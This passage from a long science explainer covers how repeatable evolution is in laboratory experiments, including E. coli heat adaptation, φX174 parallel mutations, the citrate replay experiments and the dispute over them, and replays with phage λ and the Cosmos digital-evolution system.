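| Functional unit | Any mutation in the same set of genes with related functions | 31.5% |

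The gene *ybaL* illustrates the difference between the first two levels. It had mutated in 65 clones, through single-letter changes, small insertions and deletions, large deletions and one insertion of a mobile piece of DNA. Many of these mutations probably disabled the gene, which can happen in many ways. The variety was more surprising in genes that have to keep working, such as those for RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA.

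If each clone had mutated 11 of 4,000 genes at random, the average share of genes in common would have been well below 1%. The figure for functional units needs more caution, because the researchers defined the units after seeing the data, by grouping genes that had more than five mutations. Defining categories around the most frequent results tends to make those results look repeatable.

The researchers estimated how many beneficial mutations were possible from how often further samples contained new ones, since frequent new mutations imply a larger total. For the genes with more than three single-letter mutations, they estimated at least 850 possible sites, of which about 400 had appeared in the experiment. The estimate assumes that all sites are equally likely to mutate and equally beneficial. Without that assumption, the number could reach several thousand. By contrast, the list of affected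 genes and functional units was almost complete. A smaller experiment would probably have identified the main targets of selection but missed most of the individual mutations.

The clones also fell into two broad groups. All 114 had a mutation either in *rpoB* or *rpoC*, two neighbouring genes for parts of RNA polymerase, or in *rho*, a gene for a protein that stops the enzyme at the end of a gene. Few had both kinds. The most commonly mutated position in *rho* was changed in 17 clones and the most commonly mutated position in *rpoB* in 18, but no clone had changes at both. Clones with RNA polymerase mutations often had further mutations in a group of other genes, including several involved in the stress response, while clones with *rho* mutations more often had mutations in *cls* and *iclR*. Average fitness did not differ between the two groups.

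Epistasis would explain this pattern if an early mutation on one route made some later mutations useful and others useless. In many of the functional units, no clone had more than one mutation, which suggests that the first mutation removed the benefit of any others in that unit. But the researchers sequenced only the final clones, so the order of mutations is an inference. Having two routes also makes the average overlap between pairs harder to interpret. If pairs on the same route shared 40% of their mutated genes and pairs on different routes shared none, an even split between routes would give an average of about 20%. The average would be the same if all the populations took one route and every pair shared 20%.

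### Repeated changes in a small virus

Exact DNA changes are much more repeatable in the virus φX174, which infects bacteria and has a genome of only 5,386 letters. In *Exceptional Convergent Evolution in a Virus*, Bull, Badgett and colleagues (1997) adapted nine lineages to high temperature on one of two bacterial hosts. The lineages accumulated 119 single-letter changes at 68 sites, and over half of the changes were identical to a change in another lineage.

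Wichman and Brown (2010), in *Experimental evolution of viruses*, later combined data from ten experiments, with 58 lineages and 667 changes. They calculated how often random changes would fall on the same site if a quarter of the sites could not vary. Under this calculation, sites with three or more changes should have accounted for about 1% of all changes, but they accounted for more than half. When two experiments used the same conditions, about 50% of the changes arose in both.

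The small genome surely helps, since it offers fewer ways to adapt, but it can't be the whole explanation, because MS2, a virus with an even smaller genome, repeats its changes less often. The ancestor of φX174 in these experiments also had an unusual weakness, a mutation that kept it from growing well at high temperature, and lineages frequently adapted by reversing that mutation. When a single change can solve the main problem, replicate populations are likely to repeat it. An alternative mutation, in a different protein, also allowed growth in the heat and appeared in four lineages.

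The pooled figure combines different hosts, temperatures and lengths of time, and 27 of the 58 lineages began from viruses that had already evolved in earlier experiments, so the lineages did not all have the same opportunities to mutate. Wichman and Brown also compared the results with wild viruses. Of the 13 protein positions that changed most often in the laboratory, 11 also varied among wild viruses or had evolved in the laboratory to match them, so at least some of the repeated changes are not peculiar to laboratory conditions.

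Requiring a change to appear in every replicate is much stricter than requiring it to appear in two. Brown, Millstein and colleagues (2013, *Selection Affects Genes Involved in Replication during Long-Term Evolution in Experimental Populations*) grew the virus for 50 days in four vessels under two sets of conditions. Only four of 97 changes occurred in all four vessels.

Some repeated changes may owe little to selection. In *Adaptive Molecular Evolution for 13,000 Phage Generations*, Wichman, Millstein and Bull (2005) followed one lineage for 180 days and found that about 40% of its 71 protein-changing mutations and 25% of its 58 synonymous ones were already known from other work. Synonymous mutations can affect fitness in a virus with overlapping genes, but some sites may also mutate more easily than others. *Parallel evolution of full-length genomes in a long-term evolution experiment with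 phage* describes four φX174 populations grown without deliberate selection. Evolution was mostly neutral, yet identical whole genomes arose in separate populations.

### Five populations without fresh food

Evolution in *E. coli* can also be highly repeatable under the right conditions. In July 2015, Ruth Hershberg's group put five populations into rich broth and never fed them again. Most cells soon died, and the survivors have lived on the remains of the dead ever since. In *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism*, Zion, Katz and Hershberg (2024) sequenced 637 clones from the first six years. Three of the populations had developed hypermutators, so they focused on 392 clones with normal mutation rates. About 88.5% of the mutations in these clones were in 265 genes or other stretches of DNA that had mutated in at least two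 populations. Together, these make up only about 5.7% of the genome.

Even the rise and fall of lineages was partly repeatable. More than 90% of all clones had a mutation in *rpoB* or *rpoC*, often the first mutation to occur, and 18 lasting lineages descended from such mutations. Lineages with one *rpoC* mutation appeared early in all five populations and were undetectable in all five by day 127. Lineages with another also appeared early in all five, but persisted in the three that hypermutators did not take over.

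Because the 18 lineages had evolved separately, the researchers could look for pairs of mutations that tended to occur together. About a third of the repeatedly mutated stretches of DNA belonged to at least one such pair. In most of the 351 pairs they considered most reliable, the mutations always appeared in the same order, as expected if the benefit of the second depended on the first. Confirming these statistical associations would take experiments with engineered strains. But they suggest that evolution can be both contingent and repeatable, because if most populations acquire the same first mutation, they will often acquire the later mutations that depend on it too.

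The 88.5% figure is not comparable with the 20.2% of genes that two heat-adapted clones shared. Zion and colleagues sequenced many clones from each population and counted a mutation as repeated if the same stretch of DNA had mutated in any other population. This kind of rule can give a much higher percentage than comparing two clones at a time. In the heat experiment, 157 of the 634 protein-changing single-letter mutations, or about 25%, also occurred in at least one other clone, but two clones shared only 2.6% of their mutations on average. The first percentage is higher because each mutation could match one in any of 113 other clones.

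### What makes evolution more or less repeatable

Repeatability depends above all on how many useful routes exist and how much their likelihoods differ. *The probability of genetic parallelism and convergence in natural populations* estimates that when similar traits evolve independently in nature, the same genes are responsible 32% of the time in studies based on genetic crosses and 55% of the time in studies of candidate genes, which researchers select in advance. These figures correspond to about 3.1 and 1.8 equally likely genes. The same figures could also arise if many more genes can produce the trait but a few are much more likely to be involved.

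Unequal mutation rates make a match more likely, as unequal benefits do, because a mutation has to arise before selection can favour it. If n mutations are equally beneficial and the logarithms of their rates follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, *Distribution of mutation rates challenges evolutionary predictability* gives the probability of a match as e^(σ²)/n. When σ is 1, a match is about 2.7 times as likely as with equal rates. Multiplying all the rates by the same factor doesn't change the probability. The large deletions in the heat experiment are a likely example of mutation bias, since 69% of them were identical in at least two clones. Many had ends that overlapped mobile pieces of DNA, and similar sequences at two places in the genome can cause the cell to lose the stretch between them.

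Evolution tends to be more repeatable in larger populations, up to a point. In a small population, the first beneficial mutation to survive drift may spread unopposed, even if its benefit is modest. In a large one, competition between lineages favours the mutations with the greatest benefit. Das and Krug note that this makes the outcome more repeatable than Orr's model would suggest. But they also cite a 2013 study by Szendro and colleagues that found predictability does not always rise with population size.

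It is harder to say how a population's current level of adaptation affects repeatability. According to *Evolution of Escherichia coli strains under competent or compromised adaptive immunity*, models with a single fitness peak predict more parallel evolution as a population approaches the peak. However, Das and Krug observe that the benefits of mutations often vary more widely in new and harsh environments, so a few mutations may also dominate when a population is poorly adapted.

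Epistasis can reduce repeatability when different first mutations make different later ones useful, as seems to have happened with the two routes at high temperature. It can also increase repeatability among populations that share a first mutation, because fewer useful second mutations remain.

### Why the level of comparison matters

At 42.2°C, evolution was completely repeatable when measured by whether fitness increased, about 20% repeatable when measured by gene, and less than 3% repeatable when measured by mutation. Broader categories also produce more matches by chance. If two populations each acquired 11 random mutations without selection, in a genome of 4,000 equally long genes, the expected overlap between their lists of mutated genes would be about 0.1%. Sorting the same genes into 40 categories of 100 would raise the expected overlap to about 14%.

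## Restarting evolution from frozen samples: the citrate experiments

Comparing replicate populations shows how often an outcome occurred, but not when it became likely. The comparison is least informative about an outcome that occurred only once. One such outcome in the long-term *E. coli* experiment is the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen. One of the twelve populations acquired it after more than 31,000 generations, and the other eleven still lacked it after 60,000. To find out why, researchers took frozen samples from different points in the history of the population that acquired it and restarted evolution from each.

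### Food the bacteria could not use

The experiment's medium contains 1,700 micromoles of citrate per litre but only 139 of glucose. Both molecules have six carbon atoms, so the citrate offers about twelve times as much carbon. The microbiologist Bernard Davis developed the medium around 1950 for isolating mutants with penicillin, and he included citrate because it made the penicillin kill growing bacteria faster. Other laboratories adopted the recipe for other purposes and kept the same amount of citrate. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) points out that about 10 micromoles per litre would be enough to help *E. coli* take up iron.

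*E. coli* already has most of what it needs to live on citrate. It can break citrate down through the tricarboxylic acid (TCA) cycle, a series of reactions that cells use to extract energy from food. It also has a gene, *citT*, for a transporter protein that carries citrate across the cell membrane. But the cell switches this gene on only when there is no oxygen, and the flasks in the experiment are well aerated. Microbiologists have long treated the inability to grow on citrate in air as a defining trait of the species. Before the long-term experiment, the only reported spontaneous mutant that could do so was one Hall described in 1982.

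### The cloudy flask

On 25 January 2003, Tim Cooper, a postdoctoral researcher in Lenski's lab, noticed that one population, Ara−3, was much cloudier than the others. Every earlier case like this had come from contamination, so the lab discarded the culture and restarted the population from its frozen sample from generation 33,000. Within weeks the new culture turned cloudy too. Its cells could grow with citrate as their only food, and they carried two mutations that distinguish Ara−3 from the other eleven populations, so they were not contaminants.

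The researchers then tested 1,280 clones from seven frozen samples to find out when the trait had appeared. They found no citrate users at 30,000, 30,500 or 31,000 generations. Citrate users made up about 0.5% at 31,500 generations, 15% at 32,000 and 19% at 32,500, but only 1.1% at 33,000, shortly before they became the majority. The trait may have appeared before 31,500 generations without being detected. If the samples were of equal size, each contained about 183 clones, and a sample of that size would miss a trait carried by 1% of the cells about 16% of the time.

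The temporary decline probably resulted from competition. The earliest citrate users grew very slowly on citrate, so cells without the trait could outcompete them by acquiring mutations that improved growth on glucose. The population expanded several-fold only after further mutations had made citrate use much more efficient. Such weak users might have gone unnoticed in the other eleven populations, so the researchers tested more than 3,500 clones from them and found none that used citrate.

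### A rare mutation or a favourable history

By then each population had experienced billions of mutations in a genome of about 4.6 million DNA letters, so every possible single-letter change had probably occurred many times in each one. If one ordinary mutation had been enough, citrate users should have appeared early and repeatedly.

The trait may have required a very unusual mutation, such as the reversal of a particular stretch of the chromosome. In that case, any of the populations could have acquired it at any time, and Ara−3 was simply lucky. Alternatively, earlier mutations in Ara−3 may have made the trait more likely to evolve. The cells could not yet use citrate, so those mutations must have spread by chance or for some reason other than helping the cells use it.

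The trait appeared late and only once, which fits both explanations. The experiment had run for 44,000 generations when the researchers published their first results. If a rare mutation occurs at a constant rate and happens exactly once in that time, it has about a 30% chance of occurring after generation 31,000.

Restarting from both early and late samples can distinguish between the two hypotheses. If the trait depended only on a rare mutation, the same share of restarts should regain the trait whichever generation they start from. If it depended on the population's history, that share should rise once the necessary earlier mutations are present. In a replay, potentiation means this rise. Researchers can detect it without knowing which mutations caused it, but the rise would not rule out that the final mutation was also rare.

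### Three sets of restarts

*Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (Blount, Borland and Lenski, 2008) reported three replay experiments. All three used clones that could not yet grow on citrate, taken from different points between the ancestor and generation 32,500. The full counts also appear in Blount's dissertation, *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (2011).

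In the first experiment, the researchers repeated the original daily transfers. They took three clones from each of twelve time points and made a second version of each with the opposite arabinose marker, so that any accidental mixing could be detected. This gave six populations per time point, or 72 in all. The populations evolved for about 3,700 generations, or about a year and a half. Four of them became citrate users, the first after 750 generations.

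The second experiment used the same clones but a much faster test. The researchers spread about 390 million cells on each of 340 plates with citrate as the only food, then watched the plates for 59 days. Citrate users appeared on five plates. The clones that produced them had not produced any in the first experiment, although some came from the same generations as clones that had.

The third experiment was larger. The researchers took 20 new clones from each of 13 time points and grew ten cultures of each clone, along with 200 cultures of the ancestor. They concentrated each culture of 10 to 20 billion cells onto a citrate plate and waited 45 days. They tested about 40 trillion cells in total, and eight of the 2,800 cultures produced citrate users.

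| | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Daily transfers in the original medium | Citrate plates | Citrate plates |
| Number of restarts | 72 | 340 | 2,800 |
| Restarts that regained the trait | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Generations of the successful clones | 30,500; 31,500; 32,500 (two restarts) | 32,000 (four restarts); 32,500 | 20,000 (two restarts); 27,000 (two restarts); 31,000; 31,500; 32,000 (two restarts) |
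| Mean generation expected by chance | 24,917 | 26,382 | 22,571 |
| Mean generation observed | 31,750 | 32,100 | 27,563 |
| p-value | 0.0085 | 0.0007 | 0.0823 |

(The dissertation gives 28,382 as the expected mean for the second experiment, but its own counts give 26,382, the figure in the table. The reported p-value is consistent with the counts.)

### The randomization test

With so few successes, comparing success rates at each time point would have very little statistical power. The researchers instead tested whether the clones that produced citrate users came, on average, from later generations than chance would explain. If history made no difference, every restart would have had the same chance of success. They therefore assigned the observed number of successes to restarts at random a million times, calculating the average generation each time. The p-value is the share of these random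 assignments with an average at least as late as the real one.

In the first experiment, the successful clones came from generations 30,500, 31,500, 32,500 and 32,500, an average of 31,750. Fewer than 1% of the random assignments gave an average that late. The largest experiment gave the weakest result, mainly because one clone from generation 20,000 produced citrate users in two of its ten cultures.

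The researchers combined the three p-values with the Z-transformation method, which converts each one into a number of standard deviations, here about 2.39, 3.19 and 1.39. Their sum divided by the square root of three is 4.03, which gives a combined p-value of about 0.00003. Weighting the experiments by their number of successes also gave a combined p-value below 0.0001. The test probably understates the effect, because later clones tended to have larger cells and reach lower densities, so mutations had fewer chances to occur in their cultures.

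All 17 successes came from clones of generation 20,000 or later, as did about 73% of the restarts. If history made no difference, the chance that all the successes in the three experiments would fall in those generations is about 1.7%. The evidence that the trait became more likely over time is therefore stronger than the evidence that the change began by generation 20,000. That date depends on one clone, and a sample from any generation can contain a mixture of potentiated and unpotentiated cells.

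### Two mutations and a very low rate

The plates in the third experiment also provided evidence about the number of mutations involved. When a mutation occurs in a growing culture, the cell's descendants inherit it, so many mutant colonies later appear on the plate. Seven of the eight successful plates had several colonies, and one had 137. This suggests the mutation occurred before plating.

But the colonies took at least eight days to appear, and 28 days on one plate. When the researchers transferred cells from these colonies to fresh citrate plates, new colonies usually appeared within two days. Crowding did not explain the delay, because a few citrate users mixed into a dense layer of other cells formed colonies within three days. The delay therefore suggests that a mutation occurred after plating. Blount concluded that visible growth on citrate required two mutations, one in the growing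 culture and one on the plate.

The researchers also estimated how often the ancestor could have produced citrate users. If a share P₀ of cultures contains no mutants and each culture has N cells, the mutation rate is

μ = −ln(P₀)/N

None of the ancestral cultures produced a mutant, so the formula gives zero, and the researchers calculated an upper limit instead. If three mutants were expected, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none. They had tested 8.4 trillion ancestral cells, so the rate is probably no higher than 3 in 8.4 trillion, or about 3.6 × 10⁻¹³ per cell per generation. Another 9 trillion cells from clones of the first 15,000 generations also produced no citrate users.

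For comparison, the researchers grew 40 new cultures of each of seven clones that had already produced citrate users. They had chosen these clones for their earlier successes, so counting those successes would have exaggerated the rate. According to Blount's article in American Scientist, later clones produced citrate users at a much higher rate than the ancestor.

### Potentiation, actualization and refinement

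Blount and his colleagues next sequenced 29 clones from different points in the history of Ara−3 to find the mutations responsible. In their analysis, published in 2012, they divided the evolution of citrate use into three stages: potentiation, actualization and refinement.

By generation 20,000 the population had split into at least three lineages, which coexisted until after citrate use evolved. In the replay experiments, clones from all three evolved citrate use, but a larger share did so among clones from the lineage where it had originally appeared. This pattern suggests at least two potentiating changes, one shared by all three lineages and another found only in the successful one.

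The ability to use citrate probably evolved in cells with a history of adaptation to acetate. American Scientist describes how cells in Ara−3 evolved to consume glucose faster but released acetate as waste. Other cells then became better at feeding on this acetate, partly through mutations that affected the TCA cycle. Cells also process citrate through this cycle, so adapting to acetate changed how well they could use citrate.

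One of these mutations made citrate synthase, the enzyme that brings material from acetate into the TCA cycle, less sensitive to a molecule that normally inhibits it. In *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* (2015), Quandt, Gollihar and colleagues removed the mutation from the earliest known citrate user and found that the ability to take in citrate became very harmful. Some of the other eleven populations had also adapted to acetate, but none had acquired the same combination of changes.

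**Actualization.** The mutation that first produced citrate use duplicated a short stretch of DNA containing *citT*, the gene for a citrate transporter. A cell begins copying a gene at a stretch of DNA called a promoter, and the normal promoter for *citT* is inactive in oxygen. A nearby gene, *rnk*, has a promoter that is active in oxygen. The duplication placed two copies of the region end to end, so the *rnk* promoter in one copy came before *citT* in the other. The cell then began to make the transporter in air without acquiring a new gene.

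This arrangement is unstable because the two copies have the same sequence. They can recombine into a single copy, which removes the new connection between promoter and gene. If citrate use gives the cell no advantage, the duplication can easily disappear.

**Refinement.** The first citrate users could take up only a small part of the available citrate in a day. The CitT protein exchanges a molecule of citrate from outside the cell for a smaller one from inside, such as succinate. Citrate has six carbon atoms and succinate has four, so the cell gains only two carbons from each exchange unless it can recover the succinate.

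Further copies of the duplicated region strengthened the trait. In 2014, Quandt and colleagues identified another mutation, which activated *dctA*, a gene for a transporter that brings succinate back into the cell. With both transporters active, a cell can recover the succinate, exchange it for more citrate, and use all the citrate in the medium within a day. The *dctA* mutation caused the population to expand at about 33,000 generations.

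Later mutations reduced citrate synthase activity, which the earlier adaptation to acetate had increased. That increase had helped make weak citrate use possible, but it was apparently no longer useful once the cells could use citrate well.

### When the first step was useful

The replay experiments showed that late clones were more likely to become citrate users, but not why. The necessary mutations may occur more often in late clones, or they may occur equally often but be more likely to survive. Leon and colleagues investigated the second possibility by switching on *citT* in clones from throughout the population's history and measuring the effect on fitness.

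The original duplication might collapse during the measurement, so the researchers instead inserted a single copy of *citT* with the *rnk* promoter elsewhere in the chromosome. The insert also carried an antibiotic-resistance gene to help identify the modified cells, so they made control strains with the resistance gene alone. They then competed the two versions of each clone for three days in the experiment's usual medium.

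To check that the insert was a fair substitute, the researchers compared it with the real duplication in the earliest known citrate user. The duplication raised fitness by 2.2% and the insert by 2.4%, a difference well within measurement error. The insert raised the ancestor's fitness by about 1.0%. This is close to the smallest effect the method can detect, but it suggests that weak citrate use might already have been slightly beneficial on the first day of the experiment.

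They then tested 23 more clones. Switching on *citT* was harmful in 11 of them, and in five it lowered fitness by more than 20%. In two of the worst affected, the cells took much longer to start growing after a transfer. The most severe cases seem to belong to side branches of the population, so the researchers grouped related clones to estimate what happened along the line that led to citrate use:

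| Clones | Average effect of switching on *citT* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The ancestor and two early clones | +1.7% | 0.0% to +3.3% |
| Clones from 10,000 to 20,000 generations | −5.4% | −7.2% to −3.6% |
| Clones from 25,000 to 27,000 generations | +0.4% | −1.3% to +2.0% |
| Clones from 29,000 generations onward | +2.4% | +1.4% to +3.4% |

Leon and colleagues found that the first step was slightly useful at the beginning, became harmful, and then became useful again. They call the harmful phase anti-potentiation. This changed the account of potentiation based on the original replay results, which had suggested that the chance of evolving citrate use was extremely low at first and later increased.

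Leon and colleagues argue that competition from other beneficial mutations kept citrate use from evolving early, even if the first step was useful in the ancestor. A weak citrate user had to survive long enough to acquire a second mutation, such as the one that activated *dctA*. Early in the experiment, many available mutations improved growth on glucose by more than 1% or 2%, and cells carrying them would probably have driven the weak citrate users extinct. By 29,000 generations, adaptation had slowed so much that a benefit of 2.4% was larger than that of a typical successful mutation.

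The slowdown in adaptation may matter more than the change in benefit. The confidence intervals for the first and last groups overlap, and a direct comparison between the ancestor and the fully potentiated clone gave only fairly weak evidence that the benefit had increased. Even a 2.4% benefit does not guarantee success, because drift eliminates most new mutations with such a small advantage.

The researchers also tested whether citrate use had depended on the other lineages in the flask. They added the two versions of the fully potentiated clone to a thawed sample of the population from generation 31,000, together making up about 1% of the cells. The benefit of switching on *citT* was 0.9%, if anything smaller than when the two versions competed alone. Neighbouring lineages therefore do not seem to have given citrate users a direct advantage. This is compatible with the acetate explanation,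 since acetate could earlier have favoured mutations that later made citrate useful. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* takes this view, and also attributes the weak citrate users' survival to the declining supply of very beneficial mutations.

Which individual mutations changed the effect of *citT* is less certain. A mutation in *nadR*, which affects the cell's metabolism, arose on the branch where the effect became harmful, and the change in citrate synthase arose on the branch where the harm disappeared. But other mutations occurred on the same branches. All twelve populations have *nadR* mutations, so the first step towards citrate use may also have become harmful in the other eleven.

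Fitness in the flasks does not explain all the replay results. In the second and third experiments, the cells sat on plates where citrate was the only food, so a weak citrate user did not have to compete with better glucose users. Leon and colleagues argue that switching on *citT* should help any clone there. Yet late clones produced citrate users more often. Those clones may have acquired the necessary mutations more often, or the same mutations may have made them grow better on citrate. The flask and plate replays may therefore have measured partly different forms of potentiation.

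### The challenge from direct selection

In 2016 Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich argued that citrate use did not depend on historical contingency at all. Hall had obtained his mutant in 14 days, and they wanted to know why Lenski's populations had needed 15 years. They repeated Hall's approach with the strain he had used, K-12, which differs from Lenski's, and gave the bacteria citrate as their only food. Several independent cultures evolved citrate use within 12 to 100 generations.

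The mutations were similar to those in Ara−3. The cells had acquired extra copies of *citT*, and the gene had come under the control of a promoter active in the presence of oxygen. The researchers also transferred the mutation into K-12 cells that had never been exposed to citrate, and those cells could then use citrate. In another experiment, they followed Lenski's procedure but moved the cultures to fresh medium once a week instead of once a day. Citrate users appeared after one or two transfers.

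Their explanation was intermittent selection. Extra copies of *citT* arise often but can also disappear. With daily transfers, these copies may help cells after the glucose runs out but burden them when they return to fresh glucose the next day. A longer wait between transfers gives cells with the copies more time to multiply and acquire the promoter they need. Roth and Maisnier-Patin supported this interpretation in a commentary the same year.

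Leon and colleagues replied that starvation on citrate is a very different test from the long-term experiment, where cells spend only about 16 to 18 hours a day without growing. Cells that remain in a citrate medium for days or weeks gain so much from any ability to use citrate that a longer delay before growth, or a small disadvantage on glucose, hardly matters. Mutations that improve growth on glucose also no longer compete with the new trait. Blount makes a similar point in American Scientist, describing the selection used to obtain citrate users quickly as utterly unlike what *E. coli* normally encounters.

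The dispute continued in *The Journal of Physiology*, which published Root-Bernstein and Bernstein's computer model of Lenski's experiment that represented evolution as a kind of poker. Minnich and Hovde (2025) responded to the model's account of their work in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*. They maintained that citrate use was not an example of Gould's general theory, but they did not reject the theory itself.

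In their letter, Minnich and Hovde emphasize a difference between the two strains. The ancestor of Lenski's populations belongs to strain B, which has a defect in *dcuS*, a gene that helps cells detect succinate and switch on *dctA*. K-12 has a working version. Strain B therefore needs one mutation to activate *citT* and another to activate *dctA*, while K-12 needs only the first. Minnich and Hovde estimate the chance of the first mutation at about 1 in 10⁵ and the second at about 1 in 10⁹, or 1 in 10¹⁴ for both. They estimate that 33,000 generations produced about 10¹⁴ cells and conclude that citrate use appeared about when one would expect without any special history.

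This calculation is less decisive than it looks. At 500 million new cells a day, one population would produce only about 2.5 × 10¹² cells in 33,000 generations, and all twelve would produce about 3 × 10¹³. The expected number of successes across the experiment is then about 0.3, so one success among twelve populations would not be surprising. By this estimate, a long wait alone is still weak evidence for contingency.

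But multiplying the two probabilities gives the chance that both mutations occur in the same cell at about the same time. In Ara−3 they occurred separately. Weak citrate users were already present at 31,500 generations, while strong ones took over only after 33,000. If *citT* became active in 1 in 10⁵ cells, every flask would produce thousands of weak citrate users a day, and their descendants must almost always have died out before acquiring the second mutation. Leon and colleagues' fitness measurements show that the survival of these cells depended on which other mutations they carried and how fit their competitors were.

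The calculation also assumes a constant probability, so it cannot explain why late clones regained the trait more often than early ones. Directly challenging the replay result would require comparing clones from different generations under the same conditions and finding no difference.

The rapid-selection experiments show that *E. coli* can evolve citrate use quickly when citrate is the only food, and that K-12 needs no long series of preparatory mutations. They also suggest that the genetic route is fairly repeatable, since both strong and weak selection led to the activation of *citT* and both transporters were involved. The replay experiments test how likely one population was to evolve the trait from different points in its own history. A trait can evolve through the same genes each time and still be much more likely to evolve from some starting points than from others.

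Intermittent selection and contingency may be parts of the same explanation. The daily cycle could make weak citrate use beneficial for part of the day and harmful for the rest. Earlier mutations could then determine whether the net effect was positive, as the change from −5.4% to +2.4% suggests.

Minnich and Hovde also argue that if Lenski had started with K-12, all twelve populations would probably have evolved citrate use rapidly. The trait would then be highly repeatable in K-12, and the outcome of Lenski's experiment would have depended on a defect his strain had before the experiment began. Beatty calls this kind of contingency causal dependence.

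## Replays with other bacteria, viruses and computer programs

The citrate replays measured when a new trait became likely to evolve. Researchers have also used replays to study other outcomes, such as which of two competing lineages takes over or whether a lineage dies out. Some have applied the method to evolving computer programs, where they can save and restart a population exactly.

### Why a less fit lineage won

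At 500 generations, one of Lenski's twelve populations already contained several competing lineages. In *Second-order selection for evolvability in a large Escherichia coli population*, Woods, Barrick and colleagues (2011) isolated two clones with mutations that would later take over the population (the "eventual winners") and two from lineages that would later die out (the "eventual losers"). In direct competition, the winners were 6.3% less fit than the losers. If that gap had stayed the same, the winners would have gone extinct within about 350 more generations.

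The winners may have been lucky and acquired very good mutations just in time. Or they may have had more potential for improvement, in which case they should usually win a rerun. The researchers grew ten populations from each of the four clones for 883 generations, about as long as the two groups had coexisted in the original population. They took one clone from each of the 40 populations and competed the winners' descendants against the losers' descendants. The winners' descendants were about 2.1% fitter on average, although they did not win every contest.

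The winners needed several mutations to close the gap. The first beneficial mutation to spread helped them about 1.8 percentage points more than it helped the losers, so replays stopped at that point would still have shown the winners about 4.5% behind.

The winners did not mutate faster. Four sequenced descendants of the winners had gained 16 mutations in total, and four descendants of the losers had gained 15. But mutations in *spoT*, the gene that influences the activity of many other genes, had appeared in 6 of the 20 winner populations and in none of the 20 loser populations. A difference that large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. When the researchers put a *spoT* mutation into one clone from each group, it greatly helped the winner and had no detectable effect on the loser.

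They traced this epistasis to *topA*, a gene that affects how tightly the DNA is coiled. Both groups had a *topA* mutation, at neighbouring positions in the protein, but only the losers' version removed most or all of the benefit of the *spoT* mutation. The losers had adapted faster at first but could no longer gain much from one of the best later mutations. Since most of the winner populations had no *spoT* mutation, other interactions probably contributed too. The experiment also covered only two clones per group. Ten replays of one clone give a fair idea of how that clone tends to evolve, but not of how much its relatives would have differed.

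### A virus that depended on its host's mutations

The virus λ infects *E. coli* by attaching to LamB, a protein on the cell's surface. Meyer, Dobias and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and contingency in the evolution of a key innovation in phage lambda*, studied how the virus evolved to infect cells through a different protein, OmpF. Selection first favoured mutations in J, the viral protein that recognises the host, because they improved infection through LamB. Once the virus had these mutations, further ones could enable it to use OmpF. The outcome also depended on how the bacteria evolved. The virus gained this ability only after the bacteria had evolved to make less LamB, and certain other bacterial mutations prevented it.

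Gupta, Zaman and colleagues (2022) later tested this dependence with replays in *Host-parasite coevolution promotes innovation through deformations in fitness landscapes*. They started 12 populations with the virus and ancestral bacteria, which could evolve together. They started another 12 with the virus and bacteria that were already resistant because of a mutation in *malT*, a gene that controls LamB production. The virus evolved to use OmpF in three of the populations with ancestral bacteria and in none of those with resistant bacteria. Host resistance seems to have helped the virus evolve to use OmpF only if it came after the virus had adapted to the ancestral bacteria.

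The counts alone are weak evidence. If three successes fell at random among 24 populations, all three would be in the group with ancestral bacteria about 11% of the time. However, sequencing also showed that the virus had acquired fewer mutations in J when it started with resistant bacteria, as one would expect if early resistance had hindered its evolution.

### An extinction that did not recur

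After citrate use evolved in the population Ara−3, cells without the ability survived alongside the citrate users for more than 10,000 generations. They fed on glucose and on molecules the citrate users released. They disappeared between 43,500 and 44,000 generations. In *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype*, Turner, Blount and Lenski (2015) suspected that the citrate users had evolved to outcompete them.

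New beneficial mutations in the experiment take hundreds of generations to spread, so any mutation responsible for the extinction should already have been well established in the sample from generation 43,500. The researchers restarted 20 populations from that sample and 20 from generation 40,000, and let each evolve for 500 generations. They expected the extinction to recur in most of the later restarts and in few or none of the earlier ones. It did not recur in any of the 40, or in another population that they restarted from generation 43,000 and followed for 2,500 generations.

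With no extinctions in 20 replays, the chance of extinction in each could still be as high as about 14%. The researchers therefore also tested whether the lost lineage could return, by adding a clone of it from generation 43,000 to citrate users from before and after the extinction. In cultures of a single citrate-using clone, the lineage grew about 1,000-fold within a week when they added about 3,000 cells per millilitre, and declined to the same level when they added 30 million. It also invaded whole populations from after the extinction, which should have been impossible if the citrate users had evolved to exclude it. In populations from generation 50,000, it reached only about a tenth of its usual density, so some citrate users had apparently begun to exploit the niche it had left.

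Drift can't explain the extinction either. The flask held more than 10 million cells of the lineage before each transfer, and each cell had a 99% chance of being left behind. The probability that all of them were left behind is less than 0.99 to the power of 10 million, or about 1 in 10^43,648. Turner and colleagues concluded that the cause was probably some unknown rare accident, such as soap residue in the flask. A restart can reproduce the effects of whatever was in the frozen sample, but it will not normally reproduce an accident that happened afterward. The researchers continued the 2,500-generation replay as a thirteenth population, Ara−7, to compare a history without the extinction to the original one.

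### Nineteen runs with different seeds

An experimenter using a computer can rule out dirty glassware and control chance through the seed. In *Replaying the Tape*, Taylor and Hallam (1998) used Cosmos, a system in which small programs collect energy and copy themselves with occasional errors. They ran it 19 times with the same ancestral programs and settings, changing only the seed. This is a parallel replay because every run started from the beginning.

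Five of the twelve measures they tracked, including population size and the age at which programs died, showed no trend and were generally similar across runs. The other seven, including program length and diversity, changed over time and often differed between runs.

To compare two runs on one of these seven measures, Taylor and Hallam took the measure's value at ten equally spaced times in each run and calculated the average gap. If the runs were equivalent, swapping their values at any of those times should make no difference. They therefore calculated the average gap for all 2^10, or 1,024, combinations of swaps. The p-value was the share of combinations with a gap at least as large as the real one in the same direction. They did this for all 171 pairs of runs.

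Depending on the measure, a run differed at the 5% level from an average of 3.9 to 13.3 of the 18 others. At the 0.1% level, the range was 0 to 6.3. Taylor and Hallam estimated that the true number was probably about 6 to 10, or between a third and a half of the other runs. From this they derived a rule of thumb. If a rerun has at most a 2/3 chance of being statistically equivalent to the original, the number of reruns n needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one difference satisfies

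(2/3)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 7.39

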